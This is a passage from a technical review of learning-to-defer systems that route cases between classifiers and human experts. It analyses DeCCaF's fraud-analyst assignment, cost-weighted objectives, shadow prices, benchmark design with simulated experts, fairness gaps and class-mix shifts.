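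DeCCaF had no clear advantage in the scenario with the 5% alert rate and the lowest cost ratio, where it beat random assignment in 56% of the variations and one-versus-all in 52%. At this cost ratio, the models that predict whether an analyst will be correct did worse than chance under both alert rates. Given one case that an analyst got right and one that the analyst got wrong, they scored the first higher less than half the time.

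The model may have failed because it had too few examples of missed fraud to learn from. Missed frauds were only about 0.3% of the analysts' decisions in these scenarios, or roughly nine of each analyst's 2,900 answers. Because a missed fraud has 88 times the weight of a false alarm, those nine cases strongly influence what the model learns about an analyst.

Even so, DeCCaF cut costs by about 15% at the same ratio under the 15% alert rate. Alves and colleagues note that a system can still gain by choosing well which alerts the classifier should handle, because the classifier's probabilities were reliable.

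Alves and colleagues count DeCCaF as significantly better than one-versus-all in five of the six scenarios. Their test treats the 25 variations as independent, but all 25 share the same nine analysts and test alerts, and they use only five different training samples. The results are therefore good evidence that DeCCaF works better for those teams, but weaker evidence about other teams.

They also conclude that modelling the analysts jointly helps. The experiment doesn't establish this, because DeCCaF also assigned whole batches with a solver, while one-versus-all handled alerts one at a time. The two methods were about equally good at ranking each analyst's right and wrong answers, and neither had better-calibrated probabilities at every cost ratio. The solver could therefore account for much of the difference in results. Giving the one-versus-all estimates to the same solver would show whether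 joint modelling itself helps.

### What reweighting does to batch assignment

Training on cost-weighted data makes it easy to find the lowest-cost option for a single case, but it creates a problem when an analyst doesn't have time to review every case.

Let a missed fraud cost 1 and a false alarm cost ρ. If an application has fraud probability p, the average cost of an error on it is

E[c|x] = p + ρ(1 − p)

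Let π̃_a(x) be the reweighted probability that option a gives the right answer. As before, the option's expected cost is E[c|x] · (1 − π̃_a(x)), and the first factor cancels when the system compares options for one application. For a batch, the total expected cost is the sum of these products, so minimising it means maximising

Σ_i E[c|x_i] · π̃_{a_i}(x_i)

where a_i is the option chosen for application i. The factor no longer cancels because it differs between applications. With ρ = 0.057, it is about 0.076 when the fraud probability is 0.02 and 0.53 when it is 0.5. Raising the reweighted probability of a right answer by one percentage point therefore saves seven times as much on the second application as on the first.

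The published objective of Alves and colleagues sums the probabilities without this factor. They also print it as a minimisation, although they describe the aim as maximising the chance of correct decisions. The printed formula therefore can't be exactly what they ran, and their code may include the factor. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a thesis that builds on DeCCaF, Pearson (2024) prints the objective as a maximisation but also leaves out the factor.

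Suppose two applications have fraud probabilities of 2% and 50%, and an analyst has time to review only one. On either application, the analyst would catch a fraud 99% of the time and clear a legitimate applicant 80% of the time. The classifier decides the other application.

| | 2% chance of fraud | 50% chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's cheapest answer | Accept | Reject |
| Expected cost of that answer | 0.0200 | 0.0285 |
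| Expected cost with the analyst | 0.0114 | 0.0107 |
| Saving from using the analyst | 0.0086 | 0.0178 |
| Reweighted chance that the classifier is right | 73.6% | 94.6% |
| Reweighted chance that the analyst is right | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Increase from using the analyst | 11.4 points | 3.4 points |

Without the factor, the solver gives the analyst the 2% application because the increase in probability is larger there. The total expected cost is then 0.0399, which is 30% higher than the 0.0307 that would result from giving the analyst the 50% application.

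Omitting the factor matters more when the costs are more unequal. Between fraud probabilities of 5% and 50%, the factor rises about eightfold at a cost ratio of 0.0114, fivefold at 0.057 and twofold at 0.285. If the experiments did omit it, including it could probably improve DeCCaF's results, especially at the lower ratios. But the published figures don't show by how much, and the factor can't make up for poor estimates of the analysts' accuracy.

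To correct the objective, the bank multiplies the classifier's reweighted odds of fraud for each application by ρ, which recovers p. For the second application, the reweighted probability of 94.6% corresponds to odds of about 17.5. Multiplying by 0.057 gives odds of about 1, or a probability of 50%. The class-weighted version of the decoupled method avoids the problem because it divides the values for every case by the same constant.

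### Putting a price on an expert's time

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) studied how to assign tasks when each agent, a person or a model, must handle a fixed share of them. They proved that the best policy gives each agent a constant, called a shadow price, and sends each task to the agent whose chance of being right, minus this constant, is highest. The constant is high for an agent who would otherwise get too many tasks and low for one who would get too few.

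Their result is about accuracy, but the same reasoning works for unequal costs. Each case should go to the option with the lowest expected cost plus shadow price. In the example with two applications, any shadow price for the analyst between 0.0086 and 0.0178 produces the right assignment.

This price acts like a consultation price, so it must be divided by E[c|x] on the reweighted scale. At a price of 0.012, the analyst must raise the reweighted probability by 15.8 points to justify taking the 2% application, but by only 2.3 points for the 50% application. The actual increases are 11.4 and 3.4 points, so only the 50% application goes to the analyst. Omitting E[c|x] from the solver's objective requires the same increase for both.

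Wu and colleagues also show that, when each agent's share of the tasks is fixed, assigning tasks using only the agents' overall accuracy is no better than assigning them at random. If two analysts are right 90% and 70% of the time and each must take half the cases, their average accuracy is 80% unless the system can predict which cases suit which analyst. DeCCaF's gain over random assignment must therefore come from differences between cases.

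A bank that must answer applicants immediately can't wait for a full batch, so for this case Wu and colleagues adjust the prices as tasks arrive. An agent's price rises after each task it receives and falls gradually as tasks go to other agents. With their settings, if an agent entitled to 10% of tasks starts at a price of zero, receiving one task raises its price to 0.45, and the price returns to zero over the next nine tasks that go to other agents. Meanwhile, the system learns each agent's strengths from the results.

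Wu and colleagues tested this method on image, text and tabular data, mostly with two agents. It made fewer errors than random assignment at every capacity they tested. On a bank-marketing dataset, handling tasks in batches of 100 reduced errors slightly further, because the system could compare tasks before assigning them. Very large batches were worse because the system had to wait too long for feedback. Wu and colleagues leave unequal error costs to future work.

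### Later tests and missing complications

Pearson tested what happens when new applications no longer resemble the training data. He altered 20% of the test alerts by adding random noise to numerical features, switching categories at random, or both. One of his two methods identifies unfamiliar applications and sends them directly to the analysts who were most accurate in training, up to their capacity, and the solver distributes the rest. The other method makes the probability estimates less confident on unfamiliar applications.

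With heavy noise, five analysts and 40% of alerts going to people, sending unfamiliar applications directly to analysts gave a cost of 4.83 per 100 alerts, compared with 5.89 for ordinary learning to defer and 6.08 for random assignment. With noise only in the numerical features, the first two methods had costs of 5.06 and 5.07, so sending unfamiliar applications directly to analysts made almost no difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, argues that systems should switch between deferral policies according to their uncertainty. The thesis used a single cost ratio of 0.056, so it doesn't test how DeCCaF's approach performs under other costs. It also gave the solver a separate model for each analyst and didn't compare this with DeCCaF's single team model.

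*FiFAR* (2023), a related fraud dataset, provides more varied teams for such tests. It contains the answers of 50 simulated analysts and defines 300 test scenarios with different conditions, including workload limits. Feedzai, the fraud-prevention company behind DeCCaF, released the dataset in 2025 together with OpenL2D, a program for creating simulated experts (Feedzai, 2025). Researchers could use both to test whether DeCCaF's advantage depends on the particular nine analysts in each scenario, but not whether real analysts make errors like the simulated ones.

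A fixed number of cases per day is also a crude description of what a person can handle. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert's accuracy change with the number of cases already handled that day. In one simulated pattern, accuracy rises from 90% to near 100% as the expert warms up, then falls towards 70%. Each deferral therefore affects the expert's accuracy on later cases, and a system may do better to answer a moderately hard case itself and save the expert for a harder one. The paper's method, trained to plan over the whole session, was more accurate than earlier deferral methods at the same coverage. However, it handles only one expert and counts all errors equally. Fraud review would require a version that handles a team and unequal costs, which nobody has yet developed.

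Fatigue would change DeCCaF's batch assignment too. The solver assumes that an analyst's chance of being right on one application doesn't depend on the others in the batch. If accuracy falls with workload, filling every analyst's quota could lead to a higher total cost of errors than leaving some time unused, and the solver would need to choose how many cases to assign as well as which ones. DeCCaF's formulation allows quotas to be upper limits instead of exact numbers, but the solver would still need information about when an analyst is tired.

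Delays add further costs in payment fraud. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant-payment systems, includes analysts with limited time, payments that can't be reversed, and attempts to recover stolen money. The paper notes that DeCCaF and related methods have no decision deadline and no action that is both irreversible and harmful when wrong. Even the best assignment of cases to experts comes too late if it is made at the end of the day and the money left in the morning. Saketos and colleagues address part of this problem by including the cost of waiting in a queue, but they assume that experts are always right.

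*PixSim* also deals with outcomes that would be missing from a working system's records. If a bank blocks a payment, it never observes whether the payment was fraudulent. Likewise, if an analyst rejects an account application, the bank may not know whether the analyst was right. Alves and colleagues knew the true class of every application because their data were synthetic. In practice, analysts who reject many applications would leave fewer cases for measuring their false alarms.

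Alves and colleagues warn that DeCCaF might also skew the records by giving the hardest cases to the most skilled analysts. Their measured performance would then fall even though their skill hadn't, which could harm their careers because employers routinely evaluate analysts on their results. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly selected cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide data for retraining the team model as people's accuracy changes.

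## How these systems are tested and what the tests show

Like the fraud analysts, most experts in deferral research are simulated. Researchers take a labelled dataset, decide which classes an expert knows, and generate the expert's answers from the true labels. This costs less than hiring real experts and lets researchers control exactly what each expert knows, but it also determines in advance much of what a test can show.

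### The standard test

Later tests followed a design that Mozannar and Sontag used in 2020, with the CIFAR-10 expert described earlier, who is perfect on the first k classes and guesses among all ten on the rest. They varied k from 1 to 10. To leave room for improvement, they used a smaller network than usual and trained it without altered copies of the images. It reached 90.47% accuracy on its own, while networks of this type can reach 96.2%.

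They trained the classifier and router jointly with the extra-class loss, once at full weight and once with the classifier's part of the loss halved for images the expert gets right. The table shows system accuracy in percent for five values of k.

| k | Expert alone | Comparing confidences | Router trained to spot the expert's classes | Joint, full weight | Joint, half weight | Perfect routing by class |
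|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 90.47 | 89.54 | 90.41 | 90.92 | 91.4 |
| 3 | 37 | 90.71 | 89.48 | 91.47 | 91.94 | 93.3 |
| 5 | 55 | 92.52 | 90.64 | 93.40 | 93.66 | 95.2 |
| 7 | 73 | 95.50 | 95.28 | 96.49 | 97.11 | 97.1 |
| 9 | 91 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 97.70 | 99.00 | 99.0 |

The values in the last column are calculated rather than measured experimentally. The calculation assumes a router that always correctly identifies whether the image belongs to the expert's classes, and a classifier that is right 90.47% of the time on every other class. A classifier that concentrated on those other classes could be more accurate.

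Mozannar and Sontag report average gains of 1.01 points over comparing confidences and 1.94 points over the router trained to spot the expert's classes. Their results for each k show that these averages are for the half-weight version, which isn't Bayes-consistent. For k from 1 to 9, the consistent version beat comparing confidences by only 0.50 points on average and was slightly worse at k = 1, 8 and 9. The benchmark therefore supports joint training but doesn't show that consistency produces the gain. The half-weight version defers more readily whenever the expert is likely to be right, which suits an expert who is perfect on some classes and useless on the others.

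A fourth method, a mixture-of-experts loss adapted from Madras and colleagues, failed altogether for most values of k. It multiplies the classifier's loss and the expert's loss by the router's probability of choosing each. For k below 8 it almost never deferred. At k = 8 and 9 it deferred usefully about halfway through training, reaching 94.48% and 95.09%, but had stopped deferring by the end. The classifier eventually memorises its training images, so its loss on them approaches zero, while the expert's loss on a wrong answer stays at −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Deferring on the training images therefore does nothing to reduce the loss. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the router on different data.

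Joint training had a much larger advantage when data was scarce, reaching almost eight points with 2,000 training images and k = 5. Most of that came from deferring more often. The joint system kept 36% of the images, while the confidence system kept 73% and its classifier was right on only 59% of those. In both systems the expert was right on about 70% of the deferred images. A likely cause is that a network that has memorised 2,000 images tends to be overconfident on new ones. With all 50,000 training images, the two systems kept almost the same share and the advantage shrank to 0.9 points.

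### More classes and more experts

On CIFAR-100, Mozannar and Sontag made the expert right 94% of the time on the first k classes. Joint training beat comparing confidences by about 1.6 points on average for k from 30 to 90. With k = 10, however, both systems were less accurate than the classifier alone, which comparing them only with each other would not show. The classifier alone scored 79.28%, the joint system 78.67% and the confidence system 78.48%. The joint system sent 11% of images to the expert, who was right on fewer than half of them.

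Later researchers gave the system several such experts. In 2023, Mao and colleagues used two specialists on CIFAR-10. One was perfect on the first three classes, the other was perfect on the next three, and each guessed on all the rest. The system trained with their additive loss reached 92.19% accuracy, and the one trained with the one-versus-all loss reached 91.39%. They also published where each system sent the images from each group of classes.

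| True class (additive loss) | Kept by classifier | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 46.8% | 49.7% | 3.6% |
| Next three | 33.6% | 3.3% | 63.1% |
| Last four | 92.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

We can use these shares to work out where the errors come from. About 4.9% of all images went to an expert who could only guess, and guessing is wrong nine times in ten, so misrouting caused about 4.4 of the additive-loss system's 7.8 percentage points of error. The one-versus-all system lost about 4.3 points to misrouting. The two systems therefore routed about equally badly, and the additive-loss system had a lower total error because its classifier made fewer mistakes on the images it kept.

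The tests tabulated in Mao's 2025 thesis vary the number of experts and the type of cost. The classifier is a very small network, which scores 91.12% on SVHN and 70.56% on CIFAR-10 when trained alone. The experts are larger networks of the same design, with 10, 16 and 28 layers. In half of the tests, consulting an expert also has a cost, which is 0.10 to 0.14 on SVHN and 0.30 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1 for an error.

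| Dataset and training | Price | 1 expert | 2 experts | 3 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, joint | No | 92.08% | 93.18% | 93.46% |
| SVHN, joint | Yes | 92.36% | 93.23% | 93.36% |
| SVHN, two-stage | No | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| SVHN, two-stage | Yes | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | No | 73.31% | 77.12% | 78.71% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | Yes | 73.70% | 76.29% | 76.43% |
| CIFAR-10, two-stage | No | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
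| CIFAR-10, two-stage | Yes | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |

In every row of the tables, accuracy rises with the number of experts, and Mao concludes that using several experts is worthwhile. But each added expert is a bigger network than the ones before, so the pool's size and quality increase together. The tables don't include the largest network working alone, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from each. The results are compatible with the decline that Liu and colleagues found when they added dog specialists, because those specialists were all equally good.

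In the rows with a price, the system minimises errors and fees together, so accuracy is the wrong measure. In two-stage training on CIFAR-10 with three experts, the price lowers accuracy from 77.68% to 72.42%, which is 5.3 more errors per 100 images. At a price of at least 0.30, accepting those errors is better if it saves more than about 18 consultations per 100 images, but the tables don't give the number of consultations. None of the prices depends on the class, and the experts aren't class specialists, so these tables provide little evidence about experts reliable only on some classes or about errors with different costs.

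### What the design builds in

A simulated expert who is "perfect on cats" identifies every cat, even one too blurred for anyone to recognise, because the program that generates the expert's answers uses the image's label rather than the image itself. Suppose a classifier is right on half of the blurred cats. Deferring them to the simulated expert raises accuracy on those images by 50 percentage points, while deferring them to a real cat specialist, who might be right 60% of the time, would raise it by 10. Some real experts do have information that the input lacks, such as a patient's history, but in the standard test the simulated expert has this advantage on every image in its specialty.

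The boundaries are also unrealistically sharp. At k = 5, the expert's accuracy drops from 100% to 10% between the fifth class and the sixth, so a router can choose well with only a rough idea of the class. A different ordering of the classes would probably also give a different curve. CIFAR-10 lists cats fourth and dogs sixth, and classifiers often confuse them. An expert with k = 5 is perfect on cats and guesses on dogs. The half-weight system's largest gain from a single extra class, 2.4 points, comes when dogs join the specialty.

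In the standard test, the expert guesses uniformly outside the specialty, so no wrong answer is more common than another. The test therefore can't show whether a method accounts for which mistakes an expert tends to make. Most tests also count all errors equally.

Skill is also constant within each class. Mozannar and Sontag relaxed this in a test on CheXpert, a set of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, treating five findings as separate yes-or-no questions. Their simulated expert's answers still came from the labels, but their accuracy depended on whether the film showed a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker. They measured each system by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random film with the finding above a random film without it. When the expert was right on every film with a device and on 70% of the others, the best AUROC from joint training was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than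 the best from comparing confidences, depending on the finding. A router can therefore learn strengths that don't follow the classes, at least when something visible in the image marks them.

### Testing under unequal costs

An example with 1,000 patients shows what a test needs to measure. Suppose 500 have a 2% chance of disease, 300 have a 20% chance and 200 have a 65% chance, so 200 are ill in total. As in the earlier disease example, expert A detects 50% of ill patients and clears 98% of healthy ones, while expert B detects 95% and clears 75%. A false alarm costs 1. Each row gives the expected total cost.

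| System | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal router for equal costs | 69 | 487 |
| Ideal router for misses costing 10 | 148 | 220 |
| Classifier alone, adjusted to the costs | 140 | 410 |
| Everyone to A | 116 | 1,016 |
| Everyone to B | 210 | 300 |
| Random assignment | 147 | 680 |

The router for equal costs is right 93% of the time, and the other router is right 85% of the time. If a miss costs 10, the more accurate router has more than twice the cost of the other, and sending everyone to B would cost less. The two routers have the same cost when a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. A test should therefore report expected cost over a range of ratios, adjusting or retraining each system for every ratio, because the better system can change with the ratio.

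The difference comes from how often each router errs on each class. The router for equal costs misses 23% of ill patients and raises false alarms on 3% of healthy ones, while the other router misses 4% and raises false alarms on 17%. Readers with different costs can use these rates to calculate the expected cost of either router.

Accuracy on the cases that a system keeps can be misleading. In the CheXpert test, one baseline deferred only when its classifier was unsure. Most films lack any given finding, so the classifier was very confident in its negative answers, and the baseline never deferred them. As expected, this baseline had the highest accuracy of the methods on the films it kept, but those films included any on which the classifier had confidently missed disease. For detecting an enlarged heart, when fewer than half the films were kept, its AUROC on kept films was at least 0.2 lower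 than that of joint training.

Researchers should also report coverage and the number of cases sent to each expert. In the example, the classifier keeps 50% of patients when a miss costs 1, but only 20% when it costs 10. Researchers should also measure the classifier's accuracy on all cases, including those it defers. Otherwise they won't know how it performs when experts are unavailable. Cao and colleagues used this measure to find the weak classifier behind an accurate system.

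The estimated expert utilities need a separate check. When a system estimates an 80% chance that an expert is right, the expert should be right in about 80% of those cases. This has to hold within each class too. If the expert is right on 95% of the pneumonia films in that group and 65% of the fractures, the average can be 80% while the estimate for each class is off by 15 points. The check requires expert answers on cases that the system wouldn't defer, so researchers can't do it with a working system's records alone.

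Each baseline rules out a different explanation for a good result. Beating the best single expert shows that choosing between experts helps. Comparing the system with random assignment that gives each source the same number of cases as the system does shows how much of the gain comes from matching cases to experts and how much from simply using them. The ideal router gives the best achievable result, but researchers can calculate it only when they know the true probabilities, as in a simulation.

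Some papers use a looser upper limit, which counts a case as solvable if any source got it right. Lucky guesses inflate it. If twenty experts each guess at random among ten classes, at least one will be right 88% of the time, but a router that has to choose an expert before seeing the answers can't expect more than 10% accuracy.

Rare, high-cost errors also make the results uncertain. In the example, the router for misses costing 10 is expected to make 8 misses. Chance would often change that number by about 3 in either direction, which would change the total cost by 30, or 14%. A large test set can still contain too few ill patients to show which of two good systems is better.

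### When the mix of classes changes

Each class is equally common in the training and test data of benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but in hospitals some conditions are more common than others, and the mix varies between hospitals. Moving a system to another hospital can therefore change which expert is best to defer to, even if each expert is as accurate on every class as before.

In this example, the lung and bone specialists from the first table work at a hospital where clear films, pneumonia and fractures are equally common. One film has a class posterior of 10% clear, 30% pneumonia and 60% fracture. The bone specialist's utility for this film is 0.78 and the lung specialist's is 0.615, so it should go to the bone specialist.

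Suppose the system moves to a clinic where 80% of films are clear, 15% show pneumonia and 5% show a fracture, and films of each class look the same in both places. To get the posterior at the clinic, we multiply each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

| | First hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the film is clear | 10% | 51.6% |
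| Chance of pneumonia | 30% | 29.0% |
| Chance of a fracture | 60% | 19.4% |
| Lung specialist's utility | 0.615 | 0.818 |
| Bone specialist's utility | 0.780 | 0.765 |

The confusion matrices are the same in both columns, but the best expert differs. A router that still used the first hospital's estimates would choose the bone specialist and lose about five points of accuracy on such films.

A system that stores the class posterior and the confusion matrices separately can make this correction without new expert answers. A network that estimates only each expert's chance of being right can't, because its output of 0.78 doesn't show how much each class contributes. Its developers would have to retrain it on reweighted data. Researchers can test for the problem by reweighting their test cases to several plausible class mixes, but this won't reproduce a change in the cases themselves, such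 as milder fractures at a clinic.

### A fair expert in a less fair system

Error rates can also differ between groups of people. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They used a language model to identify tweets in African-American English, and simulated experts whose accuracy could depend on whether a tweet was in that dialect. They measured discrimination as the rate at which harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged, minus the same rate for other tweets.

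| System | Expert equally accurate on both | Expert worse on African-American English | Expert worse on other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.084 |
| Classifier alone | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Comparing confidences | 0.449 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Joint training | 0.294 | 0.37 | 0.231 |

With the fair expert, comparing confidences roughly doubled the classifier's gap, from 0.226 to 0.449. That system must have wrongly flagged at least 45% of the harmless tweets in African-American English. Joint training had almost the same accuracy (93.36% against 93.22%) and a smaller gap of 0.294. That gap was still larger than the classifier's or the expert's alone. When the expert was worse on other tweets, comparing confidences gave the smaller gap, so neither method was reliably fairer.

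A hypothetical example shows how a fair expert can widen the gap between two groups' rates of wrongly flagged tweets. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 45 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 22 of 100 other harmless tweets, a gap of 0.23. Its confidence is low on most of the 22 but high on most of the 45, perhaps because it treats features of the dialect as signs of abuse. The router therefore sends the expert 20 of the 22 but only 10 of the 45, and the expert wrongly flags one in ten from either group. The number of wrongly flagged tweets falls to 36 in African-American English and 4 in the other group, so both groups are better off, but the gap grows to 0.32.

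Checking the classifier and the experts separately would miss this, because the gap depends on whose mistakes the router lets into the final decisions. Researchers need to measure the complete system's errors for each group, as for each class.

### Experts whose mistakes come from the input

Trained specialists are somewhat more realistic than expert answers generated from labels. In its May 2026 experiments, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* creates a specialist network by removing 80% of the training images from every class outside its specialty. The network does badly on those classes because it has seen few examples of them, and it also makes mistakes on hard images within its specialty. The classifier trains on the full data. The datasets are CIFAR-100 and two sets of small medical images, PathMNIST (colon tissue) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions).

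Each method ranks the test images, and the paper plots system accuracy as the share of deferred images rises from 0% to 100%, over 11 runs. On unaltered data the methods perform similarly. Specialists separate them:

- **Deferring when the classifier is unsure** does extremely badly on DermaMNIST. This method ignores the expert, so it passes on difficult lesions even if the specialist has hardly seen that type.
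- **An earlier two-stage loss** also does extremely badly on DermaMNIST.
- **Predicting the difference between the expert's and the classifier's correctness** beats the density-ratio method on DermaMNIST, though with more variation between runs, but fails on PathMNIST.
- **The density-ratio method** is more robust overall, but one of its two versions also loses accuracy on PathMNIST.

A method that performs best with one kind of specialist can thus fail with another, so results on a single dataset are weak evidence. The tests also use only one expert at a time, usually a larger network than the classifier. They measure accuracy, so they don't show how the methods would handle unequal costs.

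Human answers show milder specialisation. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator using crowdworkers' labels from CIFAR-10H. The accuracy of these labels ranges from 90.5% on deer to 97.9% on horses. If a classifier were right 95% of the time on every class, a system that was given each image's class and chose the better of the classifier and the annotator for that class would reach 96.1%, less than a percentage point above the annotator's 95.2%. The best system in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment reached 96.29% without being given the class, so differences between easy and hard images within a class may also be useful.

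Averaging annotators together can also hide real specialists. If half of the crowdworkers recognised every deer and the other half recognised 81%, the average would still be 90.5%. Detecting such specialists requires many answers from each identified person, as in MiceBone.

Language models could also serve as natural specialists if their strengths differ by subject. The three Qwen models in the routing test by Cortes and colleagues differ in size, so that test can't show whether a router exploits different strengths. Routing by subject should be easier than routing by diagnosis, because a question's subject is usually clear before anyone answers it. Suppose one model is right on 90% of mathematics questions and 60% of law questions, and another has the opposite strengths. Each is right on 75% of an equal mix, and a router that identifies the subject 98% of the time reaches 89.4%. But if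 a third model is right on 88% of both subjects, routing between the specialists adds only 1.4 points. A convincing test of subject routing therefore has to compare the router with the strongest general model available and report the price of each answer.
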